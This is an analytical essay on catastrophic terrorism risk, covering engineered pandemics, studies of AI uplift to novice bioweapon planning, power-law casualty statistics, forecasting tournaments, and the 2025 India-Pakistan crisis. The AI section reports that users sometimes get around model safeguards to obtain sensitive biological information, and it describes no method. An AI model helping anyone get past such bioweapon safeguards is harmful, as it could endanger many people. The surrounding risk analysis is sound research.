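Sarin and biological agents that do not spread easily from person to person, such as anthrax, harm only people who come into contact with them. Anthrax sent through the mail in 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, which suggests that a skilled insider may be more dangerous than a large but clumsy cult. Even so, the number of victims depended on how much anthrax the sender mailed and where it went.

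A contagious disease makes more of itself. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of transmission and about a million in the twentieth. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where nobody is immune at first and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

**z = 1 − e^(−Rz)**

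where R is the average number of people whom each early case infects. If R is 1.5, about 58 percent of people catch the disease. If R is 2, about 80 percent do. The size of the original release does not appear in the equation. Once an outbreak takes hold, it makes little difference whether the attackers infected one person or a hundred, so their resources no longer limit the harm.

Real epidemics are smaller than those in this model because people keep their distance, governments close borders and scientists develop vaccines. The World Health Organization still estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. An engineered disease as harmful as COVID-19 would pass the 10-million threshold for a global catastrophe. To reach the stricter threshold of about 2 billion deaths with R at 2, a disease would have to kill around 30 percent of the people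 it infected before anyone slowed its spread.

It is uncertain whether someone could make a disease that bad. Biologists who doubt it point out that pathogens face trade-offs, since one that quickly disables its victims may have fewer chances to spread. Those who worry reply that evolution selects pathogens for how well they spread, not for how much harm they do, so a designer might combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. Causing human extinction would be even harder, because the disease would have to reach isolated communities and kill people with unusual resistance.

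Most terrorist groups also have a strong reason not to release a contagious disease. It would soon reach their own supporters, and no group fighting for territory or self-rule gains from a pandemic in its homeland. The exceptions are apocalyptic cults and individuals who want to kill indiscriminately. They are few, but one competent person might be enough to carry out such an attack.

### Whether AI models help novices

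AI models could supply some of the expertise that Aum lacked. On a written test of practical virology that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

A model that gives correct answers may still be of little use to a beginner, so researchers have also compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. In a small trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for the others. In a larger study by Scale AI and SecureBio in early 2026, which covered eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those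 without. About 90 percent of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

Results in a real laboratory were much weaker. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices in summer 2025 and gave them eight weeks to carry out tasks related to work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

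These findings fit the history of Aum, which lacked practical skill. The models helped people far more with planning and answering questions than with hands-on work. But the laboratory trial tested complete beginners using models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable. Someone with a biology degree and a few years of training might also gain more, and is probably a more realistic threat.

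AI companies tightened their safeguards before the evidence was clear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training to make such weapons. It added stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous conversations. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with its ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. Some developers also remove hazardous material from their training text.

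Determined users sometimes get around the filters. Safeguards on a company's own servers also don't apply to models that anyone can download and modify, so the physical barriers still matter. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

### Which attacks are bounded

Conventional and chemical attacks harm only people near the place of attack, and a very large one requires crowds, a vulnerable target and a weapon that works as planned. A nuclear attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but a group would need more fissile material for each additional city. The harm from a disease that does not spread between people is limited by how much of the agent the attackers can produce and deliver.

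An engineered contagious disease is the exception. The harm it could do depends on how easily it spreads, how many of the infected it kills and how fast societies respond, and attackers have little control over any of these once the outbreak has begun. For now, the main protection is that the people who would want to release such a disease have not been able to make one.

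## What casualty records and forecasts say about the largest events

Statisticians can improve somewhat on base rates by measuring how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, then extending that pattern to events larger than any on record. Nuclear war and engineered disease have almost no record to extend, so researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate how likely they are.

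### Power laws

A formula called a power law fits both the larger wars and the larger terrorist attacks. Under a power law, the chance that an event kills x people is proportional to

**x^(−α)**

for all sizes above some minimum, m. A larger α (alpha) means that big events are rarer. The chance that an event above the minimum kills at least x people is

**(x/m)^(−(α − 1))**

Events at least ten times as large are about 25 times as rare if α is 2.4, but only about three times as rare if α is 1.5.

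Whether α is above or below 2 determines which events do most of the harm. If α is 2.4, attacks that kill thousands of people are 25 times rarer than attacks that kill hundreds. Each kills ten times as many people, so together they cause less than half as many deaths. If α is 1.5, the bigger attacks are only about three times rarer, so they cause about three times as many deaths. Each further tenfold increase in size adds even more deaths, so the mean is infinite. The mean is finite only if α exceeds 2, and the variance, which measures how widely events scatter around the mean, only if α exceeds 3.

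Any real list of wars has an average death toll, but if α is below 2, a single new war can change that average drastically. To illustrate, Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines an America where heights follow a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

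### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to examine whether the attacks of September 2001 were a statistical outlier. About 8.3 percent of recent attacks had killed ten or more people, and a power law with an exponent (α) of about 2.4 fitted the death tolls of these larger attacks well.

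To avoid assuming the answer, they removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The largest attack left in the data was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in 2007. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample, and calculated how likely 40 years of terrorism would be to include an attack as large as the one on New York.

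The power law gave a chance of 30 to 35 percent. Two other curves, which fitted the data about as well but had thinner tails, gave 19 and 11 percent. By any of these estimates, the attack was unusual but not extremely improbable. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack that large at 19 to 46 percent if terrorists carried out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 4 to 12 percent if they carried out 400. None occurred, but this is only weak evidence against the method, since all of these estimates were below 50 percent.

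The statisticians Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) objected, in *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, to the method's assumption that every death toll is an independent draw from a single distribution that is the same in every country and year. They also tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Ranges that should have contained the true probability 90 percent of the time contained it only 64 percent of the time in one test and 71 percent in another. In the second test, the method also tended to estimate a heavier tail than the true one.

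In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that the power law was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of why terrorist attacks would follow it, and that more flexible curves risk fitting noise. They accepted that there is no clear statistical way to choose between curves that fit equally well but give different answers. If the real tail is thinner than theirs, very large attacks are rarer than they estimated. But their estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that nothing changes, and almost all the attacks in the database involved ordinary weapons.

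### Wars between states

Clauset's study of war uses a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. For the 51 wars with 7,061 or more, he estimated a power-law exponent, α, of 1.53. This is well below 2, so the largest wars account for most of the deaths. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the median for the 95 wars as 7,900.

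Other researchers get somewhat different values. *Hypothetical Control of Fatal Quarrel Variability* cites estimates of 1.8 for conventional wars and 2.5 for global terrorism. A possible reason it gives for the gap is that armies build large units that stay together, whereas terrorist groups keep breaking up and re-forming, so they can less often mount a very large attack.

In Clauset's data, a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and he found no clear sign that the frequency or size of wars had changed. If both stay the same, the chance of a war that kills at least as many soldiers as the Second World War did is about 43 percent per century.

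Casualty records alone cannot settle whether nuclear deterrence has worked, though many people credit it for the long absence of war between major powers since 1945. Clauset counted only five large wars (those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths) that began between 1940 and 2003. But when he simulated history with an unchanging risk of war, 62 percent of the simulations contained a stretch at least as peaceful. He calculated that the peace would have to last about another century before these statistics alone could show that the risk had fallen. Clauset accepts that there is other evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make wars less likely.

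### Extending both curves to a billion deaths

A naive way to compare the worst cases is to extend each curve to a billion deaths. The table multiplies the number of large events per century by the chance that any one of them kills at least that many people.

| Step | Wars between states | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Events per century | 52 | 33,200 |
| Minimum size for the power law | 7,061 battle deaths | 10 deaths |
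| Share of events above the minimum | 54% | 8.3% |
| Large events per century | 28 | 2,700 |
| Formula for one of these reaching a billion | (1,000,000,000/7,061)^(−0.53) | (1,000,000,000/10)^(−1.4) |
| Chance of one reaching a billion | 1 in 540 | 1 in 160 billion |
| Chance per century | about 5% | about 1 in 60 million |

By this estimate, a war is about three million times as likely as a terrorist attack to kill a billion people in the next century. Clauset's more careful calculation for war gives a similar risk. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports that his median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths was 1,339 years, which is also about 5 percent per century if the annual risk is steady. But he told the magazine, with good reason, that nobody should use such figures as predictions.

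Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the data. A billion is 60 times the battle deaths of the Second World War and more than 360,000 times the deaths in the New York attack, so small errors in α have large effects. If α for war is 1.8 instead of 1.53, the chance per century drops from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. The figure for terrorism is even less stable. Clauset and Woodard found an α of only 1.93 for attacks in which the attackers and targets came from different countries. Using those attacks alone raises the chance of a billion deaths from 1 in 60 million to about 1 in 60,000.

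The data also contain no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states and no engineered pandemic, the events that matter most. Most of the attackers in the terrorism database used guns and bombs, and a curve fitted to their attacks cannot give the risk from a disease that spreads by itself. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a separate estimate for biological and chemical attacks, in which attacks ten times as large are only about three times as rare. Assuming one such attack a year, as the paper does, the chance of one killing a billion people would be about 0.3 percent per century, nearly 200,000 times the figure for terrorism as a whole. However, the paper counts Aum Shinrikyo's attacks among those with over 1,000 casualties, so the estimate may include injuries as well as deaths.

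Clauset's figures for war include only soldiers killed in battle, because the civilian share of deaths varies so much from war to war. A billion battle deaths is hardly conceivable, since it is more than 30 times the number of people now serving in the world's armed forces. A nuclear war could still kill a billion people, but most of them would be civilians, and the curve for battle deaths does not cover civilian deaths.

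### The limit set by world population

A power law has no upper limit, but no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their estimates. They studied 565 conflicts and mass killings from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and scaled the death tolls up to match today's population. The mean again appeared to be infinite. Since that is impossible, they replaced each death toll, Y, with a stretched version, Z:

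**Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))**

Here H is the world population, which Cirillo and Taleb took as 7.2 billion, L is the smallest death toll they include, and ln is the natural logarithm. For most wars Z is almost the same as Y, but Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. They could therefore fit a curve with no upper limit to Z and convert the result back into deaths. This gives a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean" because it includes wars that the curve allows but that have not happened.

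For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after scaling, the average death toll in the data was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Across the thresholds Cirillo and Taleb tried, the shadow mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the ordinary average. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives a ratio of at least three. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the past average badly understates the danger of war.

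This correction is probably in the right direction, because a short record will usually miss the rarest and largest events, but its size is less certain. The extra deaths come from assuming that the same curve continues up to the whole of humanity, which no data can confirm. Scaling deaths to the modern world population also greatly increases the toll of some ancient conflicts. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period lasted about 60 years and killed perhaps 38 million people, or 19 percent of the world's population at the time, so they count as about 1.35 billion deaths. Clauset objects to such scaling because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

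Deaths from disease may follow a similar pattern. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to past pandemics and also finds a mean death toll that looks infinite until deaths are capped at the world's population. If a terrorist group managed to start a pandemic, the history of pandemics would be a better guide to the possible death toll than the history of terrorism.

### Why civil wars tend to stop growing

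To investigate why wars between states can grow so large, Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how annual battle deaths changed from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's, so a ratio above 1 means that the war escalated. In both civil wars and wars between states, annual deaths had about a 10 percent chance of roughly doubling with each further year of fighting, and a 1 percent chance of increasing tenfold or more.

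The researchers found that civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths in a year tended to become less deadly the next year. They found no such tendency in large wars between states, which were as likely to escalate further as to calm down. In their simulations, this difference explained much of why civil wars produce fewer of the very largest death tolls.

Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels run short of people and money, while states can tax, conscript and call on allies. If so, there should be exceptions when rebels act like a state, as in the Chinese and American civil wars, or have foreign support. Clauset and colleagues count nearly a million battle deaths in the Afghan war of 1979 to 1992, in which the United States armed the rebels.

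The study does not cover terrorism, but the same limits should apply even more strongly to terrorist groups, most of which are smaller and poorer than rebel armies. Consistent with this, deaths from terrorism peaked in 2015, when Islamic State governed and taxed large parts of Iraq and Syria. The evidence on wars between states is thin, though, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. A group's lack of people and money also would not contain a disease it had already released or a war that states had joined.

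### Forecasts of nuclear war

The largest attempt to collect forecasts of these dangers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts in various fields. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and could earn money by persuading others. The table shows the median answer in each group. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

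| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Disease, natural or engineered, causes extinction | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The two groups differed by a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of seven on extinction. The institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

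Participants also disagreed about which past rate to start from. Nobody has ever used nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, so many took the rate as zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change the forecast tenfold or more. Participants who gave more weight to Cold War near misses tended to give higher forecasts, but there is no agreed way to judge how close each one came to war.

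The questions covered nuclear attacks by terrorists as well as by states. Some forecasters ruled out a terrorist catastrophe on this scale because they thought no group could get hundreds of weapons. In a separate question, forecasters estimated who would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030. The median superforecaster gave Russia a 1 percent chance and non-state groups 0.02 percent.

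*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), a later study, used a much lower threshold. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster said 1 percent, according to the announcement, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (PR Newswire).

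It is hard to know which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within about two years, so they may be no better than others at forecasting the rest of the century. The experts in the tournament were not a representative sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that few people changed their minds despite months of argument. Estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million.

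### Forecasts of engineered disease

The tournament's forecasts of disease are even less reliable. The organisers feared that discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about the worst diseases only in private surveys before and after the event, without arguments or explanations. Only seven specialists answered the final survey, and their median for extinction was more than 80 times the superforecasters'. Williams's summary of the results notes that the two groups were much closer on particular causes, such as laboratory accidents and biological weapons, so at least one group's overall estimate may be inconsistent with its estimates for those causes. Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is higher still, at 3.3 percent by 2120, but it covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

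The groups also disagreed about whether nuclear weapons or disease is the greater danger. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about six times as likely as disease to cause extinction, but the disease specialists gave extinction from disease a higher probability than the nuclear specialists gave extinction from nuclear weapons.

Forecasts of biological attacks rely on judgement more than most forecasts do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that computer security experts can check their judgements against decades of recorded attacks, while biological weapons experts mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

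Most recent forecasts concern how much AI might add to the danger. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

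The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake, overestimating how well novices with AI models would do at laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of those with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5 percent did. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40 percent, and superforecasters were the closest, at 16 percent.

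After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. These figures include laboratory accidents, so the risk from terrorism alone must be lower. Individual estimates varied widely in the first survey, with a quarter of the forecasters putting the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter at 1 percent or more.

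Some published forecasts look far more alarming because they include less severe events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose estimated chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years stayed above 10 percent even with practical countermeasures. But the survey's examples of catastrophic harm include a loss of more than $100 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's consensus forecast was a 7 percent chance of a major biological event caused by bioengineering before 2030, but its question also covered diseases of animals and crops.

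GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model to estimate that AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain. The figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people. If they are roughly right, the added risk alone would cause more than twice as many expected deaths a year as all terrorist attacks caused in 2025, though most decades would pass without such an epidemic.

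## How a terrorist attack could set off a larger disaster

Governments' responses to a terrorist attack can kill far more people than the attack itself, but comparisons of nuclear war and terrorism usually count the two dangers separately. In June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. An attack today could lead to a larger disaster if it drew nuclear-armed states into a war, if the attacked country's own response did great harm, or if a government mistook a terrorist bomb for an attack by another state.

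### The India-Pakistan crisis of 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists near Pahalgam, in the part of Kashmir that India administers and Pakistan claims. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, a little-known group, claimed the attack twice and published a photograph of the site, according to a United Nations monitoring team quoted in ThePrint's *TRF published photo of Pahalgam attack site, twice claimed responsibility* (2025). The group later withdrew its claim.

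The next day, India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it, suggested that India had staged the killings, and offered to take part in a joint investigation. India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty (2026) that this was because Pakistan had done little with the evidence India gave it after the 2008 attack on Mumbai. McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* draws on 30 interviews with experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries.

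In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), a reconstruction of the crisis, the political scientist Christopher Clary notes that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the Resistance Front, but most governments believed India because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militants. In July the United States called the group a front for the Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba. The Wire pointed out that the UN team reported conflicting views from member states without endorsing any of them. Lieber and Press's high attribution rates do not settle a case like this, because they measure how often the group behind an attack is identified, not how often its sponsor is.

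India first suspended the 1960 treaty that divides the Indus rivers between the two countries, and Pakistan replied that diverting the water would be an act of war. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Seven were in or near Kashmir, and two were in Pakistan's Punjabi heartland, which India had not attacked so deeply since the 1971 war. India avoided military targets and says it told Pakistan over a military hotline that it would stop there if Pakistan did. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 40 civilians. Its air force may have shot down as many as four Indian aircraft, and Clary thinks the fighting could have ended that day, with each side able to claim it had made its point.

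Pakistan instead appears to have sent waves of drones into India on the next two nights, and publicly denied it. India responded by attacking air-defence sites, including a radar in Lahore. Because of the denial, many Pakistanis saw India's attacks as fresh aggression rather than a reply.

The fighting peaked in the early hours of 10 May. India hit at least eleven military sites, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases. One Indian target was the Nur Khan airbase, which is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. McClafferty considers this strike the most likely cause of unintended escalation, because Pakistan could have seen it as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear command. Former Indian officers said this was not the aim, though one called the choice of target a message that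 India could reach anywhere in Pakistan.

A few hours later, the Pakistani military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. By mid-morning the defence minister said that no meeting was planned. The military's announcement was the most open nuclear signal of the crisis, and many earlier crises had involved more such signals.

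US Vice President J.D. Vance said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving intelligence that officials described as alarming, he telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Some reports say the attack on Nur Khan caused the alarm, but Vance called several hours before it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then seems to have persuaded Pakistan's army chief to agree to a ceasefire. The two countries' directors of military operations settled it over their hotline on the afternoon of 10 May.

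Clary estimates that the four days of fighting killed fewer than 200 people. More than 50 of them died in firing near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, about twice as many as died in the Pahalgam attack.

### Five crises and what limited them

The 2025 crisis was the fifth since 2001 in which an attack that India blamed on Pakistan-based militants raised fears of war.

| Attack | Killed | India's military response | What limited the crisis |
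|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament in Delhi, 2001 | 9 | Massed its army on the border for months | American mediation and Pakistani promises to curb militants |
| Mumbai, 2008 | 166 | None | India relied on diplomatic pressure |
| Uri, 2016 | 19 | Raids just across the Line of Control | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
| Pulwama, 2019 | 40 | Airstrike in undisputed Pakistani territory | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot |
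| Pahalgam, 2025 | 26 | Missiles and drones against sites across Pakistan | American mediation and the military hotline |

India's response has become more forceful, but not because the attacks have become deadlier. The Mumbai attack killed more people than the other four combined, and India did not strike back. The risk of war after an attack therefore depends less on the death toll than on how the attacked country's government has decided to respond to such attacks. After the 2025 ceasefire, Modi announced that India would answer any future attack with force and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them.

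Analysts disagree about why India and Pakistan stopped fighting in 2025. Clary gives both governments much of the credit for choosing their targets with some care. Neither country is known to have sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and their ground troops fought only in Kashmir. Pakistan thanked the United States for the ceasefire, while India insists that the two countries arranged it themselves. Dawn's *Crisis brakes*, a Pakistani commentary, calls American intervention decisive but warns that it depended on who happened to be in office. China and Russia stayed out, and Saudi and Iranian envoys achieved little.

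Pakistan's nuclear signals may have been part of that diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) studied the same five crises and found that signals in South Asia did not follow the Cold War pattern of two rivals trying to frighten each other, and were often closer to ordinary diplomatic messages. Clary adds that some earlier Pakistani moves seem to have been meant mainly for Washington. If alarming the United States reliably gets it to step in, Pakistan has a reason to let a crisis look dangerous, which can increase the actual danger.

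The two countries also drew opposite lessons. India believes it showed that it can punish Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, while Pakistan believes its own strikes showed that India cannot. McClafferty argues that these beliefs may lead both countries to take greater risks in the next confrontation, which one interviewee predicted "will not start from zero".

An attack in Pakistan could also start the next crisis if Pakistan adopted Modi's rule. In December 2026 an attack on the Reko Diq mine in Pakistan's Balochistan province killed nine people. Pakistan said that India had supported the insurgents responsible, and India called this baseless, according to Free Press Journal's *'Storm Brewing?'* (2026).

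None of the five crises led to the use of nuclear weapons, but five are too few to show whether the risk in each was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### The wars after September 2001

A country's response to a terrorist attack can do enormous harm even without nuclear weapons. The United States invaded Afghanistan within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and Iraq in 2003, and its campaign against terrorism later spread to dozens of countries. *Human Costs*, from Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates that violence killed over 940,000 people, including more than 432,000 civilians, in Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen between 2001 and 2023.

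In *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11*, the project's director, Savell (2026), puts the total at perhaps 4.5 to 4.7 million deaths, including people who died because the wars destroyed hospitals, water supplies and livelihoods. Savell also estimates that the wars cost the United States $8 trillion from late 2001 through 2022, including the expected cost of veterans' care for decades to come.

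The figure for violent deaths is an incomplete count, because the American military did not keep track of everyone its operations killed and much of the fighting took place in remote areas (The Intercept, 2021). The figure for indirect deaths comes from multiplying violent deaths by four, an average ratio from earlier wars. The Express Tribune reports the project's 2023 estimate as 3,588,000 to 3,716,000, exactly four times the 897,000 to 929,000 violent deaths that the project had counted by 2021.

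That average may not fit these wars. The ratio depends on how poor a country was beforehand, how long the fighting lasted and how much aid arrived. When other researchers applied the average to Gaza in 2024, the economist Michael Spagat objected that the ratio varied too widely between wars to support such an estimate. If there were two indirect deaths for each violent one, the total for the wars after 2001 would be about 2.7 million instead of 4.5 million.

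It is also unclear how many of these deaths resulted from the American response. Syria's war grew out of a 2011 uprising against its government, and Yemen's was largely a struggle between local factions and their foreign backers. The Express Tribune notes that the project does not blame any one country. Even if the response caused only a tenth of the violent deaths, that would be about 94,000 people, more than 30 times the number killed in September 2001.

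### Whether overreaction can end a democracy

Some writers think the response to terrorism can also threaten a country's form of government, which would make terrorism an existential threat to a state, though not to humanity. Damon Linker argued this in *The real existential threat of radical Islam*, published in The Week. He accepted that terrorists could not conquer the United States or any other Western country. But after the September 11 attacks, the United States started two wars, greatly expanded surveillance, secretly tortured prisoners and made it easier for presidents to order the killing of suspects abroad, including American citizens. France restricted civil liberties after the 2015 attacks. Linker feared that each new attack would lead democracies to give up more of their freedom.

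Governments could choose not to take these measures, but Linker thought a government that refused to restrict liberties would face irresistible demands to do so after the next attack. He was answering the writer Will Wilkinson, who had pointed out that Americans are more likely to die from lightning than from an attack by a Muslim terrorist. Linker thought this was irrelevant because frightened people do not reason that way.

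Linker seems right that fear makes restraint difficult, but wrong that it makes restraint impossible. India's government held back after the Mumbai attack and won a national election six months later. Some of the harm can also be reversed. President Obama banned torture in 2009, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. Other powers have lasted longer, and Savell observes that the Trump administration has used counterterrorism to justify airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Linker's remedy, to wipe out the terrorists or fight until they give up, would require the kind of open-ended campaign that did much of the damage he describes.

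The United States and France have lost some freedoms but still hold competitive elections. Weaker democracies are in more danger. In January 2022 army officers in Burkina Faso overthrew the elected president, citing his failure to stop jihadist attacks. Terrorism helped end a democratic government there, although the officers chose to seize power.

If a government will predictably overreact to a terrorist attack, a forecast of the attack's likely harm should include the harm from the overreaction, even though the government chooses it. That choice still matters for blame and for prevention, since the government can reduce this harm without catching any terrorists.

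### A nuclear explosion of unknown origin

In the 1950s American strategists worried about "catalytic" war, in which a small nuclear power, usually assumed to be China, would trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. The worry faded once it was clear that either superpower could devastate a country that tried this. A terrorist group with no territory might fear retaliation less. The strategic scholar Robert Ayson concluded in 2010 that it was "just possible" for a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, to lead to a massive nuclear exchange between states.

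Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes how a terrorist attack could lead to nuclear war in Northeast Asia. After an explosion in China, for example, suspicion might fall on Russia, the United States or North Korea, and the attackers could encourage it by falsely claiming to have a state's support. Hayes doubts that the explosion would cause a nuclear war by itself, but it might do so during a crisis, when leaders are exhausted and governments have begun to relax the safeguards against unauthorised launches so that they can fire quickly if ordered. A government that suspected a rival might then raise its alert level, and the rival might take this as preparation for an attack.

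The main reason for doubt is that a single explosion gives a large nuclear power little need to retaliate quickly. An attack meant to disarm the United States or Russia would involve hundreds of missiles, which satellites and radar would detect. A bomb in a truck leaves no missile track and leaves the victim's submarines intact, so the government can wait for investigators to identify the attacker. Governments have also shown restraint after smaller shocks. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Hayes accepts that a terrorist bomb might lead rivals to slow down and hunt for the culprits together, but considers this much less likely than escalation.

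The argument for patience is weaker in South Asia, where missiles arrive within minutes and a bomb in the capital might kill the people who would have to decide how to respond. India waited fifteen days after the Pahalgam attack before it struck. But if a nuclear bomb had exploded in Rawalpindi early on 10 May 2025, while Indian missiles were landing nearby, Pakistani commanders would probably have blamed India at once. They would also have had trouble checking who was responsible. Faked recordings circulated during the crisis, including some of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat, and interviewees from both countries told McClafferty that they had struggled to tell real reports from false ones.

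According to Hayes, analysts have put the chance of an unintended nuclear war between states at 0.1 to 1 percent a year, but these estimates have no objective basis. Terrorism probably accounts for a small part of the true risk, because a group would have to get a working bomb and then, by luck or design, set it off when two nuclear powers were close to war.

### How to count indirect harm

The expected loss from an attack should include the wars it might cause:

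**L = D + t × W**

L is the total expected number of deaths, D is the number expected from the attack itself, t is the added chance that the attack triggers a war, and W is the number of people that war would kill.

Suppose a terrorist attack kills 30 people in a country with a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the government blames the rival, a 40 percent chance that it then strikes, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that the fighting becomes nuclear. Multiplying these gives t, the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, as 1 in 10,000. If that war would kill 20 million people, not counting any famine caused by a colder climate, the expected loss from nuclear war is 2,000 deaths. The attack's total expected loss is then 2,030 deaths, of which the 30 direct deaths make up less than 2 percent.

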